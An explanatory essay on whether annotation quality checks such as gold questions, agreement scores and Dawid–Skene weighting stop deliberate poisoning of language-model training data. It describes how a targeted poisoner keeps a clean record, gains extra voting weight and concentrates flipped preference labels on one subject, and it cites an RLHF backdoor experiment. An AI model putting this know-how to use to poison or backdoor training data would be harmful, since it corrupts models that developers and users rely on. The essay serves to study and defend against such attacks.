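# Does quality control against careless annotators also defend against deliberate data poisoning?

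## Annotation, its quality checks and what a poisoner wants

Data annotation is the work of labelling, writing and judging the examples a machine-learning system learns from. In its older form, a person looks at a photograph and picks a category from a list. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, annotators write good answers, compare a model's answers, and mark them against criteria. AI developers often buy this work in bulk from outside vendors. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors' projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand people.

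Some of those people will do bad work, and developers and vendors spend a good deal on quality control to catch it. Many of the checks were developed on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments and the usual problem is an annotator who wants the money without the effort. A poisoner deliberately submits wrong or loaded data to change what the model learns. Checks against laziness may not catch poisoners, because they may have every reason to work carefully.

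### From an annotator's choice to a model's behaviour

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The one with only initial training names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. The other, which has also been through the later stages of training, replies in two concise sentences. Annotators supply much of the data for those later stages, in two main forms.

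A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote to show how the model should reply. Developers fine-tune the model on many demonstrations, which means adjusting it to make it more likely to produce the demonstrated text, one word fragment at a time. Anything the annotator writes in the answer, including falsehoods, goes directly into training.

A preference comparison asks less of the annotator, who reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers and picks the better one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, published 233,319 such comparisons from annotators in five countries. These records, called preference data, usually train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to give any answer a score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, set out the standard formula, which links the scores of two answers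 A and B to the chance that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. An answer that scores two points above its rival is predicted to win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted probabilities fit people's recorded choices. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model toward the answers that scored well. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. Wang and colleagues note that models trained without this penalty tend to end up producing nonsense.

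A preference label therefore affects the finished model indirectly, through the reward model. The reward model is there to score the many answers that no annotator saw, so an error that follows a pattern can spread well beyond the mislabeled items.

### What each check measures

Requesters, who commission the work, usually set an entry test before the paid work begins. The test has questions with known answers, and people who reach a threshold are admitted. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning of AI models, tested twelve candidates on telling similar labels apart and accepted the eight who scored above 60%. Such a test measures whether people can do the task when they try, but not whether they will keep trying once admitted. Screening by track record should show who keeps trying, but it can fail. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit,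 the usual Mechanical Turk thresholds (98% approval, at least 1,000 tasks) did not keep out prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them. According to the researchers, many requesters fear bad reviews and are reluctant to reject anyone's work.

Gold questions test annotators during the job itself. The requester mixes in items with known answers and tracks how many each annotator gets right. Someone who clicks at random has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten two-option gold questions all right, so the method is good at catching guessers. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that researchers rate it among the most objective measures of a worker's performance, though good gold questions are expensive to make. If the right answer is nearly always "no", however, a person who always clicks "no" will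 pass. Gold questions are harder to make for preference data because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, a true answer often does not exist. They then have to come from easy comparisons, where one response is plainly worse.

When nobody knows the right answer, requesters collect several annotators' judgments of the same item. This practice, called redundancy, lets them take a majority vote and calculate an agreement score, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two groups of annotators for *HarmThoughts* scored 0.74 and 0.80. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models, reported a score of 0.701 and discarded 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a preferred output.

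Agreement measures how consistent annotators are with one another, and honest annotators often disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that "helpful" and "harmless" can be read in several ways, so two annotators with the same values may still choose differently. Annotators' values also differ. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want the reply to draw on their faith, while others would want it to be secular. Neither choice is a mistake, but a filter that keeps only consensus labels would treat one of them as noise.

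Reliability scores measure how much each annotator agrees with the others. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, eight annotators labelled each post, and the researchers computed how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the other seven. They deleted the labels of anyone below 25% and had the posts labelled again. More elaborate statistical models estimate each annotator's competence and give more weight to labels from competent annotators. In both cases, the score is an average over all of an annotator's work.

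Two people asked to write an ideal answer will almost never write the same one, so voting is of little use for demonstrations. Quality control has to depend mostly on a second reader, who judges whether the work looks acceptable. Daniel and colleagues cite evidence that expert review improves quality, but also that it is expensive enough that researchers have moved toward having experts check only part of the output. The reviewers Cox describes are themselves contractors, and one of their main jobs is spotting colleagues who have had a chatbot do the work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell the person under review why they are suspicious.

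Software can also record when annotators start and finish, and how they click, scroll and type. Researchers compare these traces with those of good workers to predict quality or cheating. One group in the survey by Daniel and colleagues found that accuracy almost doubled on some tasks when they used such traces. Cox's reviewers also treat very fast completion as a warning sign. All of these checks measure outward signs of effort.

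### Four kinds of bad annotator

Writers on crowd work use "malicious" loosely. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, apply it both to people who sabotage a task and to people who rush it for the money. The "malicious" workers in *Brexit Means Brexit* had simply not read the posts. A finding that some check removes malicious workers may therefore show only that it removes lazy ones. Sorting people by what they want helps avoid this confusion.

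An unskilled annotator wants to do the job well but lacks the ability. The errors are concentrated in hard items, where two labels look alike or the language is unfamiliar. This person wants to pass the checks to get paid but has no trick for doing so, and entry tests, gold questions and training deal with the problem reasonably well. The checks also flag some honest workers. Gadiraju and colleagues surveyed 1,000 crowd workers, and of the 665 whose answers were less than perfect, a little over 6% had given valid answers throughout and failed only an attention question.

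Careless annotators want to finish quickly, and many filters assume that they answer at random. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the only two suitable data sets they could find with spammers already identified (19 of 123 annotators in one, 40 of 207 in the other). Most of the spammers gave answers whose overall spread matched that of honest annotators, and the few who stood out gave the same answer repeatedly. Three common filters that use only the labels did best when they removed just a few percent of annotators. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the honest one, often because the filters discarded people who sincerely disagreed. On one of the data sets, no filter ever classified the spammers better than removing nobody. Two data sets of opinion tasks are limited evidence, but they suggest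 that quality control can struggle even with the careless annotators it was designed to catch. These annotators at least don't work hard to pass the checks, because they want to be paid for little effort.

A payment fraudster wants money for work not done and puts effort into looking legitimate. The fraudster's errors fall wherever nobody is checking. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, 568 people passed both attention questions, but only 335 of them gave perfect responses. Of the other 233, more than a fifth were what the researchers call smart deceivers, who obeyed the format, took care not to trip the checks, and filled in keywords such as "one, two, three". They also worked more slowly than the crude cheats, which makes timing less useful for detecting them. Fraudsters now paste in chatbot answers, which one of Cox's sources calls pretty much the one thing that gets a contractor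 thrown out at once.

A poisoner introduces errors deliberately, corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves as the poisoner wishes. In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts only items on a chosen subject or with a chosen feature, and annotates the rest honestly. A backdoor has a narrower effect, because the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in its input.

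Wang and colleagues built an ordinary poisoning attack and a backdoor, using a small open model and a data set of 330,000 comparisons. The goal was longer answers, which cost customers more where providers charge by length. When the researchers reversed a carefully chosen 5% of the preference labels, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73% of test prompts. When they picked the 5% at random from labels that could serve the goal, it did so on 57%. Questions beginning with "How" triggered the backdoor, and the backdoored model gave the longer answer on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

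An outside classifier rated 7.4% of the clean model's answers harmful, compared with 9.9% after the carefully chosen reversals and 13.7% after the random ones. An ordinary safety test would therefore have shown more harm from the random reversals than from the targeted ones. However, the researchers could search the whole data set for the labels most worth reversing, and reversing 5% of them meant changing about 16,500 labels. No single annotator has that kind of access. The experiment is good evidence of how a model responds to chosen errors, but weaker evidence of what one annotator could do.

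A fraudster and a poisoner are easy to confuse because both may pass the same checks. If each is rating answers about consumer products, the fraudster tries to guess which items are gold questions, answers those properly and clicks through the rest. The fraudster doesn't care which of the rest are wrong, and the errors point in no particular direction. The poisoner rates nearly everything honestly and gives false ratings only on, say, comparisons that mention one company, always in that company's favour. Theorists treat these as different kinds of error, and they call for different remedies. Each correct label helps the poisoner stay on the project and, where the requester weights votes by reliability, gives the poisoner's later false labels more weight.

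Some saboteurs are less patient. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, in order to damage the models' training. Someone who does this on every kind of item will fail gold questions at least as badly as a guesser, so a project with enough gold questions should catch them without knowing their motive. Gadiraju and colleagues concede that nobody can learn a worker's real intentions from the responses alone.

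### Three positions on what quality control is worth

People more often assume than state that quality control is largely enough to stop poisoners. Daniel and colleagues come close to stating it when they list rejecting attackers among the ordinary quality assurance measures, although they also report that platforms at the time defended poorly against attack. The best reason for the view is that honest work dilutes the poisoner's false labels. A poisoner has to gain access, do mostly honest work to keep it, and can then affect only a small part of the data, where other annotators may outvote the false labels. The saboteur who spoke to Cox doubted having made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

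A more cautious position holds that quality control makes attacks more expensive but leaves targeted ones possible. Each check removes an easy way of doing damage, so the remaining attackers must recruit more people or spend more hours on honest work as cover. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, argue for the claim about cost. They hired workers through one task to attack another, and about a third were willing to pass on potentially sensitive information from the target task; higher pay doubled that share. They conclude that the cost of hiring people to act maliciously can be measured and that task designers can use it. However, leaking information is different from mislabelling, and a payment that a third of workers accept is not a strong deterrent. The claim about targeted attacks rests on the simpler argument that checks cannot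 catch someone who is honest on every item they cover.

The third position is that quality control gives false assurance. A careful poisoner will have a clean record on gold questions and a high reliability score, so a developer who takes these as proof of sound data will check less carefully and may even promote the poisoner to reviewer. A poisoner may also need very little bad data. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards institute NIST, puts the amount that can make a model fail at about 0.001% of the training data, or one item in 100,000. That figure concerns poisoning in general, and the slides add only that fine-tuning may also be susceptible. If the figure for annotation is close to that, one poisoner could be enough, and a filter that discards the worst few percent of annotators may not remove that person.

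## What theory says about careless errors and chosen errors

Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate. The limit depends mostly on how the errors arise. A learner can tolerate almost half of its labels being wrong if the errors are random, but 1% can be too many if an adversary chooses them.

### Random errors cost data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, officers search every traveller and tell the official the result, so each traveller is an example with a yes-or-no label. Occasionally a label is wrong, because a search misses contraband or because somebody has hidden it in an innocent person's bag. In the model, these errors happen independently, with the same probability η for every traveller. η must be below one half, because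 at one half the labels carry no information about who is a smuggler.

The official has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Call the share of travellers that a rule gets wrong R. The rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

$$\text{disagreement} = R(1-\eta) + (1-R)\eta = \eta + R(1-2\eta)$$

A perfect rule therefore disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every worse rule disagrees with more. Noise does not change the order of the rules, but it shrinks the gaps between them. At 40% noise, the perfect rule disagrees with 40% of labels, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 42%. The gap is two percentage points, compared with ten if the labels were clean. A gap one fifth the size takes 25 times as much data to measure, because sampling error falls with the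 square root of the sample size.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the general result. To end up with a rule whose error is below ε, with probability at least 1−δ, a learner choosing among |H| candidate rules needs no more than this many examples:

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

Random errors at rate η multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1−2η)², which is about 1.6 at 10% noise, 4 at 25%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. On this account, a requester can make up for careless annotators by buying more labels. Cutting random error from 25% to 10% helps about as much as buying two and a half times as many labels.

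The result needs errors to be spread evenly, because an average noise rate under half doesn't protect an item, or a subject, on which most of the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird show this with an example of two items. Item *a* makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. Item *b* makes up the other 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. Average noise is 49.2%, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that reverses *a* disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses it instead. More data would only make the learner more likely to get *a* wrong.

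### Errors that somebody chooses

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace the unlucky search with an adversary. With probability η, the learner receives whatever example the adversary likes, item and label both. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

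$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 1%, that is 0.99%.

The proof is short, and the customs hall can illustrate it. Suppose that 1% of travellers carry cellos, and that two candidate rules differ only in whether they class cellists as smugglers. Whichever rule is true, the adversary uses every opportunity to present a cellist with a search result that contradicts it. If η is the malicious rate and ε is 1%, correctly labelled cellists turn up with probability (1−η)ε and falsely labelled ones with probability η. These are equal at η = 0.99%, so the official sees guilty and innocent cellists equally often under either rule. More travellers would not change that split, so the official has to guess, and a wrong guess means being wrong about 1% of travellers. Kearns and Li also show that learning is possible at lower malicious rates. With a finite list of rules and enough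 data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples still works while the rate is below a quarter of ε.

A theorem by Sloan, which Diochnos proves in the survey, shows that malice does not explain the gap between "almost half" and 0.99%. Sloan's liar can give either label on a random share η of the items, taking account of everything that has happened so far, but cannot choose which items those are. A learner facing this liar needs no more data than one facing random noise at the same rate. If the liar reverses every label they can, the result is random noise. Each time the liar leaves a label correct instead, the true rule disagrees with one fewer label, and no bad rule's disagreements fall by more than one, so the true rule's lead never shrinks.

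Chosen errors do damage because the poisoner can concentrate them on particular items. Diochnos works through a case in which the poisoner sees the clean data and picks which labels to reverse. To make the learner wrong about a group that makes up 1% of the data, the poisoner has to reverse just over half of that group's labels, or a little over 0.5% of all labels. A larger sample does not help if the poisoner's share of it stays the same.

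Annotators can be in any of these positions, depending on how the project assigns work. Someone who labels whatever arrives, in random order, is close to Sloan's liar. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) describes crowdsourcing sites where workers pick the tasks that interest them, which lets a poisoner choose tasks on a single subject. Someone who writes demonstrations makes up both the question and the answer, and so has nearly as much power as Kearns and Li's adversary.

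### Why the bounds do not carry over to language models

Neither 0.99% nor "almost half" is a safe level of poisoning for a language model. Kearns and Li's bound is a worst case. The cellist proof works because the official has no other information about cellists, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about most subjects before annotation begins. Real data may also be much easier to learn from than the data in the proof.

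In another respect the bounds are too generous, because they measure average error on ordinary items. If a model is wrong about every item of one kind and right about all others, and that kind makes up 1% of the items, its average error is only 1%. A user who accepts 1% error will accept this model, even if those errors are the ones an attacker wanted. A backdoor is even harder to detect this way, because its trigger may never occur among ordinary items, in which case it adds nothing to the average error.

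*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attack closer to what a poisoner wants. The adversary knows one item that the learner will face later and may replace a share η of the training examples to make the learner fail on it. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of items they can label in every possible combination. With simple rules (d = 2) and 0.25% of the data poisoned, dη is 0.5%. With rules so flexible that d is in the thousands, dη exceeds 100%, which is no use to a developer because no error rate can be higher than that.

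Training also differs from the procedure in the theorems, which searches a list of rules for the one that disagrees least often with the data. Developers do not do this, and Angluin and Laird show that it can be computationally infeasible even for very simple rules. The theorems also treat each label as right or wrong, while answers to open questions are not that simple. Finally, the bounds all concern the poisoned share of the data, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the number of poisoned samples can matter more.

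The split between random and chosen errors reappears in theory written for preference data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) assumes that each preference label flips with the same probability η. Rearranging its condition for low error shows that the number of comparisons needed again grows as 1/(1−2η)², apart from a logarithmic factor. *SquareχPO* (2025) treats random flipping as a weaker kind of corruption than the one it is designed to resist, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the item. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) comes closest to modeling a real poisoner. Its attacker chooses which labels to reverse, while the developer has no clean data for comparison and knows only an upper limit on the number reversed. The guarantees it seeks depend on that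 limit and on how the comparisons relate to one another, so the percentage of poisoned labels alone would not determine whether they hold.

### 250 false labels among 100,000

Simple arithmetic is more useful to a requester than the bounds. Suppose a project has 100,000 comparisons. Each has two options, one of them right, and receives one label. Honest annotators choose wrongly 10% of the time, and a poisoner reverses 250 labels.

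The overall error rate rises by at most 0.25 percentage points, and by slightly less if some of the 250 would have been wrong anyway. Suppose that an auditor rechecks 1,000 items drawn at random. The standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ points}$$

so the shift is about a quarter of the ordinary wobble between one audit and the next. For an 80% chance of noticing it, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need

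$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.0025^2} \approx 113{,}000 \text{ items}$$

which is more than the project has. Rechecking all 100,000 would give a chance of about 75%. Even that figure flatters the audit, since it takes for granted that the auditor never errs and knows that the honest rate is exactly 10%. No real project knows its honest error rate to a quarter of a point.

The effect of the 250 false labels depends on where they are. If they are scattered over every subject, they act like a little extra random noise, and by the 1/(1−2η)² formula about 1,300 more comparisons would make up for them. But suppose 400 of the comparisons mention one company, and all 250 false labels are among them. Honest annotators get about 15 of the other 150 wrong, so 265 of the 400 labels are wrong, or 66%. The project's overall error rate is still about 10.2%, but the reward model learns from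 mostly false labels on this subject, as Angluin and Laird's learner did with item *a*. An auditor who sampled 50 of those 400 comparisons would expect to find 33 wrong labels instead of 5, but would first have to think of checking the comparisons that mention this company.

Sloan's theorem suggests how hard it is for one person to get into this position. If the project assigns comparisons at random, an annotator would have to label about 62,500 of the 100,000 to expect to receive 250 of the 400. But an annotator who can browse and choose comparisons could label 250 of the 400 in a few days.

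### Gold questions and a narrow subject

Suppose the pass mark is 14 out of 20 on gold questions with two options. Someone who flips a coin passes 5.8% of the time, while an honest annotator with a 10% error rate passes 99.8% of the time. With 40 gold questions and a pass mark of 28, the coin-flipper's chance of passing drops to 0.8%. Adding questions helps this much because a guesser risks a wrong answer on every one.

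A poisoner is at risk only on the chosen subject. Let that subject make up 0.1% of the items, and let the requester draw 100 gold questions at random from the same mixture. The chance that at least one of them touches the subject is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

In the other 90.5% of cases, a poisoner who is careful elsewhere gets a perfect score. If one question is about the subject and the poisoner answers it falsely, the score is 99%. Honest colleagues who err 10% of the time average 90%, so ranking annotators by score will put the poisoner near the top.

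Adding more random gold questions is an inefficient remedy. Two hundred of them raise the chance that a poisoner gets one on the targeted subject to 18%, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 per annotator. A requester can make this certain by writing one gold question about each subject that somebody might want to corrupt, provided that the list includes the right subject and the poisoner cannot tell the question from ordinary work. The requester must also act on a single wrong answer. If the only rule is that scores must stay above 70%, a poisoner who gets only that question wrong will still pass.

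Whether gold questions cover sensitive subjects and how the requester responds to one failure therefore matter more than the average score. Honest annotators with a 10% error rate miss about ten gold questions in every hundred, so a requester who dismissed people for one miss would soon lose almost all of them. The requester can reasonably respond to a wrong answer by checking the same person's other labels on the same subject, though this becomes tedious if honest annotators often miss gold questions.

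### Honest error as cover

Ordinary quality control can help defend against poisoning, even if nobody on the project is thinking about attackers, because it removes honest errors that make a poisoner's errors harder to detect. In the audit above, a requester who reduced honest error from 10% to 1% would need about 12,400 items instead of 113,000 to detect the same quarter-point shift.

A majority vote is more likely to pick the wrong label when one annotator errs on purpose. Suppose three people label each item, and each honest annotator errs with the same probability p on every item, independently of the others. If all three are honest, the wrong label wins when at least two of them err, which has probability 3p²(1−p) + p³. Now suppose one of the three is an insider who knows the right answer and always votes for the wrong one. A mistake by either honest annotator is then enough, which has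 probability 1 − (1−p)² if their errors are also independent of the insider's choice of items.

| Honest error rate | Wrong label wins, three honest votes | Wrong label wins, one insider | Insider votes needed for 250 wrong final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 9.8% | about 2,560 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 19.0% | about 1,320 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 43.8% | about 570 |

When honest annotators err 25% of the time, the insider gets the desired result nearly half the time. When they err 5% of the time, the insider succeeds about once in ten attempts and needs four and a half times as many false votes to do the same damage. Adding votes also reduces the insider's success more when the honest annotators are accurate. With five votes, one of them the insider's, the wrong label wins 26% of the time at the 25% error rate and 1.4% of the time at the 5% rate.

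Those false votes are also easier to notice when honest annotators make fewer errors. At a 25% honest error rate, the insider's two colleagues outvote the insider on 56% of the corrupted items, while each annotator on an all-honest panel of three is the lone dissenter on about 19% of items. At a 5% error rate, the figures are 90% and 4.8%. The insider may just seem a bit sloppy at the higher error rate, where they dissent alone about three times as often as an honest annotator would. At the lower rate they do so about nineteen times as often, which is hard to explain as carelessness if the requester checks agreement by subject instead of averaging it over all the work.

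The accuracy of honest annotators matters even more when the requester weights votes by reliability. The standard method that Gao and Zhou analyse gives each worker a fixed probability of being right and multiplies the odds of workers who give the same answer. An insider with an estimated accuracy of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. Two honest colleagues with 75% accuracy have odds of 3 to 1 each, or 9 to 1 together, so the insider outvotes them even when they agree. If the colleagues are 95% accurate, their joint odds are 361 to 1, and they win whenever they agree. Gao and Zhou point out that the method can use a worker who is nearly always wrong by inverting the answers. Inversion doesn't help against a targeted poisoner, who is right on nearly everything. They also warn that the method is more sensitive than majority voting to workers who do not fit the model.

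Theory about attacks on a single target supports the same conclusion. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends the work of Hanneke and colleagues to problems where no rule fits the honest data perfectly. The best guarantee on the extra error an attacker can cause then worsens from about dη to about √(dη). With d = 1 and 0.25% of the data poisoned, that is an increase from 0.25% to 5%, ignoring constants. The proof starts from a coin whose tosses the learner must predict. If the honest tosses are close to evenly split, an attacker can change the prediction by altering a few of them, but if nearly all are heads, the attacker must alter a great many.

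"No rule fits perfectly" covers both annotators' mistakes and questions on which honest people differ, such as whether a reply to a bereaved user should mention faith. Quality control cannot turn these into questions with a 5% error rate, and they are natural targets for a poisoner.

The independence assumption in the voting calculations has a similar weakness, because honest errors cluster on hard items. Suppose honest annotators average a 5% error rate because they are always right on nine items in ten and right only half the time on the tenth. The insider then never wins the vote on easy items but wins 75% of the time on hard ones. An insider who can recognise hard items can therefore still win most votes on them, despite the low average error rate.

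The calculations also assume one insider per item. Two insiders on the same panel of three would win every vote, however good the third annotator is. This would be rare if the project assigns annotators at random. Two particular annotators out of 200 would share about 15 of the 100,000 items, and few if any of those would be on the subject they wanted to target.

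## Simulated attacks on crowd-labelling checks

The voting arithmetic above assumes every annotator's error rate is known. In practice, a requester has to estimate these rates from the labels, and a poisoner can influence the estimates. To measure this effect, researchers have added labels from simulated attackers to real crowd labels and counted how many of the combined answers change. Most of these tests include a weighting method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, often with majority voting for comparison.

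### How Dawid–Skene weighting works

Majority voting counts every label equally. The Dawid–Skene model uses a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true answer. For yes-or-no items, two numbers determine the table: α, the chance that the annotator says "yes" when the truth is yes, and β, the chance that the annotator says "no" when the truth is no.

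Nobody knows the true answers, so the method estimates them and the confusion matrices in turn. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the two alternating calculations, which fit into a procedure like this:

1. Make a first guess at every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses to get that person's α and β.
3. Use everyone's α and β to recalculate how likely each item is to be a "yes".
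4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label an item "yes" if its probability is above one half.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of all items that are "yes", then for each item

$$\text{odds of yes} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \prod_{\text{said yes}} \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} \times \prod_{\text{said no}} \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$$

Each annotator's answer therefore multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on that person's record:

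| Annotator | α | β | A "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrong on 10% of items | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always clicks "yes" | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Disagrees with the truth on 90% of items | 10% | 10% | 1/9 |
| Poisoner, false on a chosen 2% of items | 98% | 98% | 49 |

An answer from someone who guesses does not change the odds, nor does a "yes" from someone who clicks "yes" on everything. An answer from someone who nearly always disagrees counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose two honest annotators say "yes" to an item, while a third honest annotator, a guesser and a habitual disagreer all say "no". Majority voting gives "no" by three to two. If "yes" and "no" items are equally common, Dawid–Skene gives odds of 9 × 9 ÷ 9 × 1 × 9, or 81 to 1, in favour of "yes".

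As with the 99%-accurate insider earlier, a good record gives the poisoner extra weight. If three honest annotators say "yes" to a targeted item and two poisoners say "no", the odds are 2,401 to 729 in favour of the wrong answer. The next round of step 2 counts the poisoners' false labels as correct, so their scores rise and the honest annotators' scores fall.

Dawid–Skene handles ordinary error well when each item has several labels. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) measured this in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, using 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the annotators who had answered many of these questions were right only about half the time, about as often as if they had guessed. With two labels per item, majority voting was right on 77% of items and Dawid–Skene on 76%. With five labels the figures were 85% and 90%,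 and with eight they were 90% and 93%. Two labels per item give Dawid–Skene too little to compare, and its lead over majority voting narrows from five percentage points with five labels to three with eight.

### Good overall accuracy, bad targeted accuracy

In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested eight aggregation methods against several kinds of attack. Three were majority voting and two variants of it, MV-Soft and MV-Hard, which penalise or remove annotators based on disputed items. PM solves for the labels and the annotators' weights together. Dawid–Skene, its Bayesian relative BCC, and KOS, which gives each annotator a single reliability score, are statistical models of how annotators err. The eighth method, LAA-S, is a neural network that predicts a label from all the answers to an item, without scoring annotators.

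The researchers used two real data sets. In one, 176 annotators had judged whether pairs of shop listings described the same product, with three answers for each of 8,315 pairs. In the other, 85 annotators had judged whether tweets about companies were positive, with 20 answers for each of 1,000 tweets. Honest annotators were right about 80% of the time on both. The researchers also generated synthetic data with between 5 and 30 answers per item.

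In the simplest attack, the added annotators answered every question wrong. Majority voting lost accuracy almost in proportion to their number. Dawid–Skene held up much better while attackers were few, and it and LAA-S were the two most resilient methods overall. Dawid–Skene clearly beat majority voting on the product pairs, but no method clearly won on the tweets, where having 20 answers per tweet already protected majority voting well. Once attackers made up 40% to 50% of annotators, the statistical methods fell to zero accuracy, which is worse than guessing. A method that uses only the answers has no way to identify which of two opposing groups is honest, so when the attackers are the larger group, it rates them as reliable and treats honest answers as evidence for the opposite label.

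In the targeted attack, attackers answered falsely on a fifth of the product pairs or a tenth of the tweets, and truthfully on the rest. Overall accuracy rose as more of them joined, because their truthful answers were correct, while honest annotators got about one in five wrong. A requester who tracked overall accuracy would therefore have seen the data improve during the attack. Accuracy on the targeted items fell, most sharply under Dawid–Skene and BCC.

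LAA-S and MV-Soft did best on the targeted items, although MV-Soft had been one of the weaker methods against the blunt attack. MV-Soft calculates its penalties only from items on which annotators disagree, so an attacker gains no credit by joining a unanimous answer. LAA-S keeps no score that an attacker could build up. The paper's closing summary ranks BCC second among all methods against this attack, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that BCC and Dawid–Skene suffered the most. The order of the methods in the middle is therefore uncertain, but the summary also describes Dawid–Skene as vulnerable to every attack except the blunt one.

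As the researchers enlarged the set of targeted items, the attackers had to spread their effort and their records got worse. Beyond some point, accuracy under Dawid–Skene and BCC recovered. But on the product pairs, which had only three answers each, the attack succeeded even when the attackers targeted a large share of the items.

The researchers also gave attackers full knowledge of the aggregation method and of everyone else's answers. These attackers could bring accuracy to zero with a much smaller share of the workforce, whichever aggregation method was used. The researchers doubt that this threat is realistic. When there were few attackers, however, the simple targeted attack did more damage to its targets than the fully informed one. The comparison is loose because the informed attackers targeted far fewer items (1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the tweets), but it suggests that a targeted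 poisoner does not need inside information.

The simulated numbers of attackers are more doubtful. The experiments mostly vary the attackers' share of annotators in steps of ten percentage points, and a tenth of the annotators on a large project would be a large conspiracy. The results therefore provide little evidence about a single poisoner among 200 honest annotators.

### Poisoners with good records

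Miao and colleagues added smaller groups of attackers to the same product pairs and tweets, and to a third set in which 64 annotators had judged whether 2,134 photographed smiles were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. Dawid–Skene gave very low reliability scores to attackers who always disagreed with the consensus and scores around one half to those who answered at random, and neither group had much effect. But attackers who labelled some items honestly and others falsely got scores as high as those of honest annotators, or higher.

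Two such attackers, each labelling 250 smiles, changed the final answer on more than 10% of all the photographs. They changed over 213 answers with 500 labels. Tahmasebian and colleagues object that counting changed answers overstates the damage, since an attack sometimes corrects a wrong answer. The attackers knew the aggregation method and every honest label. When the attackers could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items, they did less damage, but their reliability scores stayed high.

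In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that attackers know how the requester combines labels, and let attackers choose which items to label. They also gave each attacker ten randomly drawn gold questions. Attackers averaged 87% on the tweets and 91% on the product pairs, compared with 80% and 79% for honest annotators. On two other data sets, about the order of events and sentence inference, attackers averaged 75% and 74%, while honest annotators averaged 84% on both. Chen, Yang and colleagues say that their attackers look more able than honest annotators on average, but their figures show this on only two of the four data sets.

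Gold questions therefore helped only a little on the other two. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, someone who is right 75% of the time passes 78% of the time, compared with 94% for an honest annotator who is right 84% of the time. These attackers also targeted as many items as possible, unlike a poisoner with a narrow subject.

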